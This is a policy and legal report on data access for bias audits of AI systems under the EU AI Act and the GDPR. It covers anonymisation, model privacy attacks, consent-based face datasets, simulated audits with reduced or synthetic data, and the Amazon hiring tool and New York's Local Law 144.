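| Duty to look for bias | Providers of high-risk systems, under Article 10(2) | Unclear whether it extended to others | Providers of high-risk systems, under Article 10(2) |

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the extension in principle. They wrote that no list of high-risk systems could include every system that might harm people, and that undetected bias might pose a wider risk than the testing itself. But they wanted the strict necessity test restored for everyone. For systems that are not high-risk, they also wanted to limit the exception to cases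 where the risk from bias was serious enough to justify using such data.

They also found the Commission's wording unclear, because it provided that the exception "may" apply to other organisations, which left open whether those organisations would have a duty to test. They asked the legislators to settle this, to specify which biases the exception covered and to give examples of systems that would need it.

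The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate, moved towards the stricter test. Its February compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), allowed the extended use only "exceptionally and where strictly necessary". The Council also predicted that organisations would need the exception less often for systems that are not high-risk, because those systems pose lower risks.

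The final law includes the strict test, a list of relevant harms, the permit and licence example and the statement that Article 4a(2) creates no duty. It omits the Council's prediction and the separate threshold of seriousness that the EDPB and EDPS requested. Under Article 4a(2), a bias qualifies if it is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

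The best argument for a wide exception is that deployers have the evidence. An employer that uses a hiring model, for example, knows who applied and what result the model gave, and it may cause bias itself through how it uses the model. A firm that sells the same model to many employers may see none of this. The high-risk list is also a poor guide to where discrimination happens, as the Breeze case showed.

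The argument for a narrow exception is that it lets fewer organisations store people's sensitive data. Van Bekkum noted that Article 10(5) had this effect because it covered only providers. Article 4a removes that protection, so any employer that uses a CV-screening model may now be able to compile a file of its applicants' ethnicity, religion or health. The EDPB and EDPS warned of potential abuse.

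Extending the exception to deployers of high-risk systems is easier to justify than extending it to all AI systems. An employer's test can reveal discrimination that deprives people of jobs. Testing a system with less influence on people's lives is likely to bring less benefit, but a leak of data about their religion or sexual orientation would do just as much harm.

### Guidance and early use

The EDPB and EDPS consider data protection authorities "first and foremost" competent to supervise the use of personal data under Article 4a. Those authorities' interpretation of the article could therefore settle several open questions, including the position of hired auditors.

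The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* that a draft would go out for public consultation in the coming months. EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė later told a conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the guidelines would cover bias detection and include concrete examples. The IAPP expected that the final version could follow by the end of 2026.

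Providers also need to know which biases they must look for, but the AI Act does not define "bias". The Commission has asked the European standards bodies for procedures to detect bias, including discrimination through proxies. The standards for high-risk systems fell behind schedule.

It is hard to establish how many organisations already use the exception, because Article 4a requires them to record their reasons for using special category data but does not require them to publish those reasons or the test results.

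## When can a model or its training data lawfully be made public?

Outside auditors cannot see the ethnicity data that an employer uses under Article 4a, but they could run their own tests if the employer published its CV-screening model or training data.

The GDPR allows two main ways to publish a model or its training data. Anonymous data fall outside the regulation, so anyone may publish them. A controller may also publish personal data if it has a lawful basis and, for data such as ethnicity, an Article 9 exception. For a public dataset, that exception is usually the explicit consent of everyone in it.

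### Why removing the names is not enough

Suppose the employer publishes these invented records of six applicants.

| Record | Sex | Age | District | Ethnic group | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | 30–39 | North | Minority | No |
| 2 | Woman | 30–39 | South | Majority | Yes |
| 3 | Woman | 40–49 | North | Majority | Yes |
| 4 | Man | 30–39 | North | Majority | No |
| 5 | Man | 40–49 | South | Minority | No |
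| 6 | Woman | 40–49 | South | Majority | Yes |

Each sex, age band and district appears in at least two records, but no two records have the same combination of all three. A former colleague who knows that a woman in her thirties from the North applied can pick out record 1 and learn her ethnic group and that the model rejected her.

Adding people to the table would help only if the columns stayed this coarse. With two sexes, 40 years of birth and 125 postcodes, there are 10,000 possible combinations. If 1,000 applicants were spread randomly and evenly over them, about 90% would have a combination that no one else shared. Real applicants cluster, so the share would be lower, but training data often have dozens of columns, which makes unique combinations more likely.

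A person can be identified without being named. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comments until 30 October, define identification as distinguishing a person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat that person differently.

Data is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in the file, though it need not be zero. If a few people remain identifiable, the EDPB treats the whole file as containing personal data unless the holder handles their records separately. This is a problem for bias audits because members of small minorities, who are often the people the audit is about, tend to have the rarest combinations of characteristics.

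Totals are safer than individual records, but a total can describe one person. If a table shows a single minority applicant in the North, whom the model rejected, anyone who knows who applied can read off the decision. Mislabelling data as anonymous can be expensive: Italy fined the company IQVIA €7 million for it, according to Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*

### Whose means of identification count

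The employer could replace the names with code numbers and keep the key. It could still identify everyone, but a university that received the file might not be able to. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on such a transfer in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes instead of names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would do this. The EDPS agreed with them, a lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, and the EDPS appealed.

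According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. They may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. But the CJEU held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. It could, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, regardless of whether Deloitte, the recipient, could identify them. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the reasoning to the GDPR.

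This could help outside auditors. If the university receives only a code, an ethnic group, a broad level of education and the model's decision for each applicant, and has no realistic way to identify anyone from these, the file could be anonymous for the university. Article 9 would then not restrict its analysis. A full CV would probably not be anonymous, because a web search on someone's career may be enough to identify them.

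An auditor hired by the controller does not get this relief, because the EDPB considers that a firm working on a controller's behalf must judge whether data is personal from the controller's perspective. The same file would therefore still be personal data for the hired auditor, and an independent auditor could have fewer duties under the GDPR than a hired one.

The employer still has its own duties, and the ruling probably doesn't exempt it from condition (d) of Article 4a, because the ethnicity data are still personal data for the employer when it sends them.

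Publication is much harder to justify than a transfer to one university, because anyone can be a recipient. In *OC v Commission*, the CJEU took into account what investigative journalists could find out when it considered whether an EU press release contained personal data. The former colleague in the example would count too. A publisher that can't identify anyone itself may still be publishing personal data. In a case about vehicle identification numbers, quoted by the European Law Blog (2024), the Court held that if repair firms could reasonably link a number to a person, the number was personal data for them and indirectly for the manufacturer that supplied it.

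Making users promise not to identify anyone is also not enough. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban like a legal prohibition, and accepts it only as a complement to technical measures. It also warns that identification gets easier over time as techniques improve and more information becomes available. When that happens, a publisher cannot recall the copies that strangers have downloaded, whereas a university that received the records could delete its copy. Pseudonymised records of individuals are therefore usually unsuitable for publication, even if an auditor could lawfully receive them.

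The definition may change, because the Commission has proposed rewriting it in line with the ruling. In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS expressed what the National Law Review called "marked unease" about the proposal.

### How a model can reveal its training data

Publishing a model instead of its training data does not always protect privacy. A model contains parameters rather than individual records, but some models still reveal information about the people whose records they were trained on.

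In a **membership inference** attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person was in the training data. Models often fit their training records better than new ones, so the attacker enters the person's details and compares the model's confidence with its usual confidence about similar people who were not in the data. If it is much higher, the person was probably in the data. Being in the data can itself be sensitive, for example if it covered only people investigated for fraud.

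In a **model inversion** attack, someone who already knows a few facts about a person uses the model to recover other facts about them. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) describes two experiments. In one, researchers who had some demographic information about patients could recover their genetic markers from models that choose the dose of a blood-thinning drug. In the other, researchers reconstructed faces from a face recognition system well enough for skilled workers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy.

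The drug experiment is disputed as evidence of a leak, because a model that has learned how dose relates to genes also helps to guess the genes of patients outside its training data. Such a guess is an inference from a medical pattern and would work just as well if the patient had stayed out of the study. The case for calling it a leak is stronger if the guesses are more accurate for people in the training data than for others. Veale and colleagues include this difference in accuracy in their description of model inversion.

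How much a model can reveal depends largely on how much it can store. For example, a formula might give a student 2 points for vocational education, 3 for being under 21 and 4 for living near their parents. Even if a developer derived those three numbers from the records of 10,000 students, the numbers cannot contain the records. A large neural network, however, may have billions of weights, enough to memorise some training examples word for word.

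A model's size is an imperfect guide to whether it reveals personal data. Suppose a simple model scores applicants by the share of past applicants from their district whom the employer hired. If only one person has ever applied from a district, its score is 0 or 1, and anyone who knows who applied can tell whether that person was hired. Some methods also store training records in the finished model. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by a boundary, keep the training examples that define it.

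### When is a model personal data?

Veale and colleagues argued that a model vulnerable to inversion should count as personal data. They compared it to a pseudonymised file, with the attacker's other information as the key. This would give people rights over the model. A company that passed it on without a legal basis could be responsible for a data breach if someone inverted it. A recipient of such a model might have to publish where its data came from, which would help auditors trace it.

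But they did not recommend basing the regulation of algorithms on this argument. They knew of no documented attack outside research, and thought it arbitrary for people's rights to depend on a security flaw that a harmful model may not have. They also noted that auditors and regulators often lack the additional data needed to show that a model leaks.

The Irish data protection authority later asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The answer in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) was no. A model built to supply information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. For other models, authorities have to decide case by case, and a model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely, allowing for all the means that someone might reasonably use:

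- extracting personal data about people in the training data from the model itself
- obtaining such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

The burden of proof falls on the developer, and the EDPB expects it to document how it selected and reduced the data, which techniques it used to prevent leaks, and how the model withstood known attacks. The documentation should also give the ratio of training data to parameters, which differs greatly between the three-number formula and the large network. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If the documentation does not show that the developer took effective measures, the authority may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rules.

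The opinion predates *EDPS v SRB* but already distinguishes between an internal model that only employees can use and a public model that unknown people can access with unknown methods. The same model might therefore count as anonymous inside a company but not after publication.

### What this means for publishing weights

A developer can usually publish a short formula derived from many people's records without breaching the GDPR, after checking that no number in it depends on just one or two people. If a public body or company still refuses to publish the formula, the reason is more likely to be trade secrecy or a fear that people will game the score than the GDPR.

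For a large network trained on personal data, publishing the weights is riskier than allowing queries. A developer that hosts a model can filter its answers, limit the number of queries and fix leaks when people report them, but these measures do not protect weights that others have downloaded. The EDPB notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may not reduce the risk of direct extraction.

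Differential privacy during training gives stronger protection because it limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Veale and colleagues warned that it was difficult to deploy and worked poorly for extreme outliers, who may be the people most in need of protection.

If the weights contain personal data, the developer can publish them only on the same conditions as any other personal data. An auditor who downloads the weights may become a controller too. The EDPB expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, at least where the model still contains personal data. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training should not affect whether its later use is lawful under the GDPR.

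For a bias auditor, losing access to a model's weights is often less serious than losing access to records of real decisions, because neither the weights nor queries to the model can replace those records.

### Two face datasets made for studying bias

Auditors of face recognition need photographs of many kinds of people, and it is hard to anonymize a face without making the photograph useless to them. Two companies tried to supply public test data, but only one got consent from the people in the photographs.

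In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations for nearly a million Flickr photographs, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The annotations included measurements of facial features and estimates of age and sex. The photographs had Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them, but a photographer's licence does not establish that the person pictured consented.

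Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Two Illinois residents sued IBM under the act in 2020, and then sued Microsoft, Amazon and other companies that had obtained IBM's face dataset. A federal court in Illinois allowed the main claims against IBM to proceed in September 2020. In October 2022, a federal court in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because the relevant events had not taken place primarily in Illinois. Neither ruling decided whether IBM had broken the law.

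The Illinois act excludes ordinary photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, so IBM's legal risk came largely from the facial measurements, which also made the collection useful for studying bias. The cases against Microsoft and Amazon show that downloading such a dataset can lead to two years of litigation even for a company that wins.

Sony AI instead obtained participants' consent for FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants submitted photographs of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. The consent forms, which Sony designed to comply with the GDPR, covered biometric and sensitive data and publication of the images. Participants can withdraw later and keep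 their payment, and Sony promises to replace their images as far as possible.

Sony used a generative model to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates in its FHIBE image dataset, then checked every image by hand. It published data on disability and pregnancy only as totals, and it forbids users from trying to identify anyone. Even with these measures, FHIBE remains personal data, which Sony publishes on the basis of consent.

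Xiang and colleagues used the dataset to test existing models on eight tasks, such as detecting a face or checking whether two pictures show the same person. Models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry, though the pattern varied between models. The detailed labels sometimes helped explain a gap. For example, face verification was less accurate for people who use "she", which the team traced to their more varied hairstyles. A developer could address that without collecting more women's faces.

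Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin when tested on FHIBE, and for lighter skin when tested on FACET, a dataset whose subjects had not given consent. For one model, the difference on FHIBE disappeared among images that showed most of the body. An auditor with only one of these datasets and no information about pose could have reported a bias in either direction.

Collecting images with consent was expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and about $450,000 in other fixed costs, or roughly $74 per published image, excluding staff time. It discarded 5,855 images because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 partly because the person submitting them might not have been the person shown. Higher pay for hard-to-recruit groups may have encouraged this fraud.

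FHIBE also has gaps in what it can test. Only 4.4% of its images come from Europe, and when people are grouped by age, pronoun, detailed ancestry and skin tone together, the median group has just nine images. The images are less varied than those taken from the web, which probably made many models score better than they would elsewhere. Xiang and colleagues present the dataset as a tool for evaluation, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to collect images this way on the scale needed for training.

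### The public summary of training content

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training, which gives auditors less information than the data itself would. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission's template for the summary covers the types of content, their approximate size, the names of large public datasets and the internet domains from which the provider scraped the most material.

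The summary is most useful when it names a public dataset, because an auditor can then examine that dataset, for example by counting how often it describes women as nurses and men as doctors. A list of domains may also show that most of the text comes from a few countries. But the template does not require figures on how much of the content is by or about each ethnic group.

It does not require such figures for the material the developer removed either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, suggest that developers filter out certain categories of data and avoid websites that typically contain them. Skipping health forums protects the people who write there, but the model may then learn less about chronic illness from people who have it.

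The employer's CV-screening model may not have a summary. A model built only to rank applicants is not general-purpose, so Article 53 does not apply to it. If the software firm built its product on a large language model, there should be a summary for the language model, but it would not cover the past hiring decisions the firm used to adapt it.

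## How wrong do audits go when data are reduced to protect privacy?

An employer that cannot publish its applicants' records may still offer an auditor a reduced version, with fewer people, fewer columns, random noise added to totals, or artificial records in place of real ones. Each method protects the applicants but can also change the gap between groups that the auditor measures. Some reductions do little harm, while others can hide a large gap or make the wrong group seem worse off.

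### A simulated audit with a known answer

Zaccour and colleagues built models from two public American datasets and audited each model with full data and then with reduced data. One dataset covers 25,835 people released on parole in the state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and its model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other comes from a government survey of 221,702 low-income people in New York State, and its model predicted who had public health insurance. The audits compared white people with Black people in the first dataset, and with Black or Native American people in the second.

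The team used 70% of each dataset to build the model and kept the rest, about 7,750 people on parole and 66,500 survey respondents, for the audit. They repeated this with 100 random splits and resampled the audit records 500 times to find the range that held 95% of the results. They treated this range as the correct answer.

The simulated auditor had one of three kinds of access:

- a confusion matrix for each group
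- individual records with each person's group and real outcome, plus the model's predictions or the chance to query it
- the same records without predictions or queries, so that the auditor had to train a copy of the model from a description of its type and settings.

An auditor could miss a real gap, report a false one, or reverse the direction of a gap. The team also counted how many estimates from reduced data fell inside the full-data range. This test is strict because the range is narrow for a large dataset, and an estimate just outside it may still lead to the right conclusion.

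The results in the table are averages over both datasets, three parity metrics, and models with small and large gaps. The rows on individual records apply only if the auditor could get predictions from the original model.

| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the full-data range |
|---|---|
| 30% of the records | 68% |
| 3% of the records | 22% |
| All records, without the weakest of 18 variables | 60% |
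| All records, without the six weakest variables | 26% |
| All records, with 1% of key values missing in one group | 72% |
| All records, with 5% of key values missing in one group | 37% |
| Totals with moderate noise (ε = 0.1) | 95% |
| Totals with strong noise (ε = 0.05) | 84% |
| Synthetic records | 4–9%, depending on the generator |

### Fewer people

Smaller samples make estimates vary more, without skewing them in a particular direction. In the parole data, one true gap was −0.07, a 7-percentage-point disadvantage for Black people. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a gap in the opposite direction, so an auditor with one of those samples would have concluded that the model was harder on white people.

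These rates are higher than random sampling alone would produce. With groups of this size and a model that flags about 70% of people, the standard formula predicts a gap in the wrong direction in roughly 1% of samples of 1,000 and 5% of samples of 500. Some of the difference probably comes from the simulation's design, which resampled the small samples and trained a new model for each split. The results are a good reason to distrust small gaps in small samples, but they do not predict the error rate of a particular audit.

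When the true gap was large, a small sample was very unlikely to reverse its direction, but could still make it look much bigger or smaller. A journalist with 500 records can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of a 40-point gap, but not of a 7-point one.

An auditor who had to train a copy of the model did about as well as one who had the original predictions when both had the same number of records left for the audit, but training the copy used 70% of the records. For the parole model, the auditor would have needed about 2.6 times as much data for at least 90% of estimates to fall within the full-data range.

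Zaccour and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs at least several hundred people in each group, even with complete data. That number is hard to reach for small minorities. If a minority makes up 2% of applicants, an employer needs 15,000 applications to supply records on 300 of its members. Under data minimisation, the employer can withhold some of the majority's records but may have to hand over all its records on the minority.

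A small sample may be enough for other questions. In American employment cases, for example, a claimant may have to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory model that worked about as well. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose training as few as seven small models on a fraction of the training data and extrapolating from them to estimate how fair a large model could be. The claimant would still need test data, and the team has tried the method only on simulated data.

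### Missing columns and missing values

An employer can remove columns that the parity metrics do not use without changing the measured gap, as long as the file it sends contains the model's original decisions.

If the auditor instead has to run the records through the model, a missing variable can change the predictions. Zaccour and colleagues removed variables one by one, starting with the least important. The parole results became unreliable after five to seven removals, and the insurance results after only two or three, because the insurance model relied on more of its variables. When the true gap was large, missing variables moved the estimate towards zero, so an auditor could miss serious bias. Auditors often don't know every variable a model uses, so they may not notice that one is missing.

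Values that are missing mostly from one group cause a different error. The team deleted values from the five most important variables, but only for the disadvantaged group. This made small true gaps look larger, because it changed the model's predictions for only that group. It also made large gaps look slightly smaller. An organisation could cause this problem by blanking out unusual values to protect people who are easy to identify, who are often members of small minorities.

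In a plain-language summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), the researchers advise taking a disparity seriously even if the data behind it are imperfect, because incomplete data tend to hide bias. This advice is reasonable when columns are missing, but less safe when the sample is small or one group has more missing values, because both problems produced false disparities in the researchers' own simulations.

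Organisations also anonymise records by making them less specific. Under k-anonymity, every record must match at least k − 1 others on the characteristics that could identify someone, so the publisher replaces exact ages with age bands and deletes the records of people who still stand out. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) found that when models were trained on data treated this way, gaps between groups could grow by up to four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times. That figure sounds worse than it is, because a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1 and so must have started at 0.0001 or less to grow that much.

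The experiment tested the fairness of models trained on anonymised data, not the accuracy of audits. But its results matter to an auditor who has to train a copy of a model on anonymised records, because the copy may have a bias that the original lacks.

### Totals with random noise

Because even a total can reveal something about one person, a publisher may apply differential privacy, which adds random noise. A smaller value of the parameter epsilon (ε) means more noise and stronger protection. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5.

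For counts, publishers often draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The amount of noise also depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the result. Each person belongs to exactly one cell of a confusion matrix, so adding or removing someone changes one count by 1. With a sensitivity of 1 and ε = 0.5:

Scale of the noise = sensitivity / ε = 1 / 0.5 = 2

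Standard deviation = √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8 people

A typical error of 2.8 is about 0.6% of a cell of 500 people, which is trivial, but 24% of a cell of 12.

Suppose that the 12 are the flagged members of a minority of 40 people, a rate of 30%. Noise in the two counts, 12 flagged and 28 not flagged, gives the rate a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Sampling error is about 7 points because the group is small, and the combined error is about 9. The same noise reduces precision far less for a majority group with 500 people flagged out of 1,000. There, the standard error is only 0.2 points from noise and 1.6 from sampling, so the combined error is still about 1.6.

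Each additional table about the same people uses up some of the protection. If an employer wants to keep the total ε at 0.5 and publishes five tables, it can give each table an ε of 0.1. The standard deviation of the noise then rises to about 14 people, which is more than the 12 people in the cell. The auditor and the employer should therefore agree in advance on the groups they want to compare.

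Zaccour and colleagues tested values of ε from 0.01 to 10. With the full audit data, they found that the metrics risked becoming unreliable only when ε was below 0.05, a level they consider unlikely in practice. With data on 1,000 people, they put that threshold at about 0.5.

Even at ε = 0.5, only 26% of the estimates from 1,000 survey respondents fell inside the full-data range when the gap was small. The noise was probably not the main reason, because the figure was 23% for a sample of about 2,000 people with no noise added. An organisation with plenty of data can add enough noise to protect people and still get a usable audit, but removing the noise will not make up for a sample that is too small.

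The team recommends publishing at least noisy confusion matrices, with the sample size and ε, but does not consider the matrices a substitute for individual records.

A developer can also apply differential privacy while training the model, which protects the people in the training data but not those in the audit data. In the parole example, this reduced accuracy from 67% to between 62% and 64%. It also made the parity metrics vary more, so an auditor would need a larger sample. When the gap was large, missing variables distorted the results more than they did for models trained without differential privacy.

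### Artificial records

Synthetic data seem to give auditors individual records without exposing real people. Zaccour and colleagues tested four programs that generate such records from a real dataset, and made 100 synthetic datasets with each.

None of the four data generators worked well. When the model had a large gap between groups, no estimate from any generator fell within the full-data range. With data from PrivBayes, which adds noise for differential privacy, the groups appeared to be treated equally whether the true gap was small or large. Data from the other three showed part of the gap but understated it. Those three did not use differential privacy, so its noise cannot fully explain the errors.

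PrivBayes scored 84% on one metric for the parole model that had a small gap between groups. This is weak evidence in its favour, because a generator whose data always show equality will look accurate when the groups are nearly equal.

The team also created the large gaps in the simulation artificially, by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. Real populations are unlikely to have this pattern, and it may be unusually hard for a generator to copy. But the generators also understated the small gaps, which came from the original data.

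Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They propose that an auditor receive the real records, make a synthetic copy and delete the originals, so that there is less to steal. In tests on three datasets, metrics calculated from the real and synthetic data differed by less than 0.1 on average, which they consider a good approximation.

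The detailed results are less reassuring. For one model that predicted income, the gap in selection rates between women and men fell from 19.3 percentage points in the real data to 1.1 in the synthetic data. For a model of reoffending built on the COMPAS records, the gap in selection rates shrank from 13.1 to 8.1 points, while the gap in false positive rates grew from 2.5 to 8.0. An average error just under 0.1 is almost 10 points, as large as many of the gaps auditors want to find.

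Their generator loses some of these gaps because it preserves only some relationships between variables. It connects the variables in a tree, built mainly from the strongest correlations. If sex and income are not directly connected, the generator can reproduce their relationship only through other variables, which may weaken it. Yuan and Wang got more accurate results when they added a direct link between the protected group and the real outcome, but whoever makes the data must then know which groups the auditor will compare.

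Generators may also reproduce some groups' data less accurately than others'. Andrey and colleagues explain that a generator may be too simple to capture one group's patterns, that it has fewer examples to learn from in a small group, and that privacy noise can obscure more of a small group's data. They suggest training a separate generator for each group, which preserves each group's patterns but leaves each generator with less data.

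Synthetic data can also combine information that no single organisation holds. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) describe a bank that knows its customers' occupations and savings but not their race. A census records occupation and race, so the bank can use occupation to link the two datasets and generate artificial customers with all three characteristics. They tested this on three datasets and report that fairness metrics from the synthetic data closely matched those from real data.

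The simplest version of the method assumes that savings do not depend on race among people with the same occupation. If Black teachers have less in savings than white teachers, the artificial customers will not reflect the difference, and an audit may miss the resulting bias. The tests were also easier than a real audit would be. In the COMPAS data, the variable that linked the two datasets was a risk score, which no census includes.

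The same experiments by Zaccour and colleagues add to the doubts about ordinary generators. One such generator, CTGAN, was trained on the complete records but reproduced the relationship between race and income badly. Its error was 0.132, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.005 for a dataset built on the assumption that race and income were unrelated.

Developers do not always check for this problem. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) examined seven works on generating tables of data and found a fairness evaluation in only two.

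For now, an auditor should rely on a synthetic dataset only if someone has compared it with the real data on the same metric and groups. An employer that relies on Article 4a of the AI Act can also cite the simulations as good grounds to argue that synthetic data are not an adequate alternative to real ethnicity data.

### When nobody recorded the groups

Real audits are often harder than these simulations. Zaccour and colleagues compared only two racial groups at a time, tested models that gave yes-or-no answers, and studied each defect in the data separately. They also assumed that the auditor knew everyone's race and actual outcome. They expect audits of smaller subgroups or more complex models to need better data.

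The auditors of REM!X, a wellbeing app, did not have this information. Alpha Health, part of the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, built the app as a prototype to suggest activities that might relieve stress. It hired the consultancy Eticas, which worked with Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and published the results as *Ethics Audit* (Martín Zamorano, Galdon Clavell and colleagues, 2020).

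The auditors first reviewed the app's use of personal data. They advised Alpha Health to stop collecting gender, which the app hardly needed for its suggestions, and warned that location data could identify people. Alpha Health removed both, along with age and education, to comply with data minimisation.

The auditors then tried to test the app for bias. They planned to sort users into groups, choose a metric and compare the suggestions each group received, but they no longer had the data to do so. For example, they could not tell whether the app showed women more often than men a suggestion to paint your nails, which came with a picture of a woman's hands.

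Alpha Health had no older data to fill the gap. Its training datasets did not record protected characteristics, and its user tests had fewer than eight participants each. The auditors instead interviewed staff, read the suggestions and studied 206 comments in Google's app store. They judged from names and pictures that women had written 61 of the comments and men about 23. This indicated that more women than men used the app, but did not show what the app had suggested to each of them.

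Martín Zamorano and colleagues considered asking a sample of users for sensitive data but decided this would be disproportionate, because the app did not allocate jobs or money and they had found no sign of serious harm. That was a defensible choice for a wellbeing app. But their statement that they found no direct evidence of discrimination carries little weight, because they had no means of measuring it.

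The GDPR did not require this outcome. Article 9 did not prevent the test because gender, age and education are not special category data, and trade secrecy did not prevent it because Alpha Health cooperated with the audit. The company and its auditors removed the data the app did not need to make suggestions before considering what data they would need to check those suggestions for bias. Alpha Health could have asked some volunteers for their gender and kept the answers separate from the app.

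The auditors similarly recommended that developers collect data on protected characteristics for testing before a product is in use, even if they do not intend to keep it, and run trials with more than 200 people. In a trial of 100 women and 100 men, if the app shows a suggestion to about half its users, the margin of error on the gap between women and men is still about 14 percentage points. Such a trial could detect that the app suggested nail polish to 70% of women and 30% of men, but it could easily miss a difference between 55% and 45%.

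## How has bias in recruitment tools stayed hidden?

By 2015 Amazon knew that its experimental tool for ranking CVs disadvantaged women. The public found out in October 2018, and only because people who knew the project talked to a journalist. Since then New York City has made employers publish audits of their hiring tools, and job applicants have sued the software company Workday for evidence about its tools. Most of the relevant data is still in private hands despite both efforts, usually for reasons unrelated to privacy law.

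### Amazon's abandoned CV-ranking tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. According to them, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to rate candidates from one to five stars. The team trained the models on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

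Each of Amazon's models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms. The models gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. Amazon made the models neutral towards those terms, but could not be sure that they wouldn't use other proxies for gender. The models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

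Amazon declined to comment on the tool's problems. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The insiders' account is good evidence that the models penalised certain words. But the account includes no scores for women and men, so nobody outside Amazon can calculate the gap or tell whether any woman lost a job because of it.

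Privacy law played no visible part in this. Dastin reports no privacy argument from Amazon, and the GDPR began to apply more than a year after the team broke up. Privacy would have been a good reason not to publish the CVs, but it would not have prevented Amazon from publishing the average rating for each sex.

Outsiders could not easily have found the bias by submitting invented CVs, because applicants did not see their star ratings. Such tests also carried a legal risk in the United States. When Dastin wrote, the American Civil Liberties Union was challenging a law that allowed the prosecution of researchers and journalists who tested hiring websites for discrimination.

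### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

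The summary has to include the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It also has to give the **impact ratio**, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

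Impact ratio for women = (40/100) / (50/100) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. American regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, though other discrimination laws still apply.

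Now suppose that another 50 people applied without stating their sex. The calculation leaves them out, so the ratio stays at 0.80. The summary has to say how many people are missing, but not what the tool decided about them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much such omissions could matter by assuming that everyone missing belonged to one group:

- If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53.
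- If all 50 were women and the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%, and the ratio would be 1.2.

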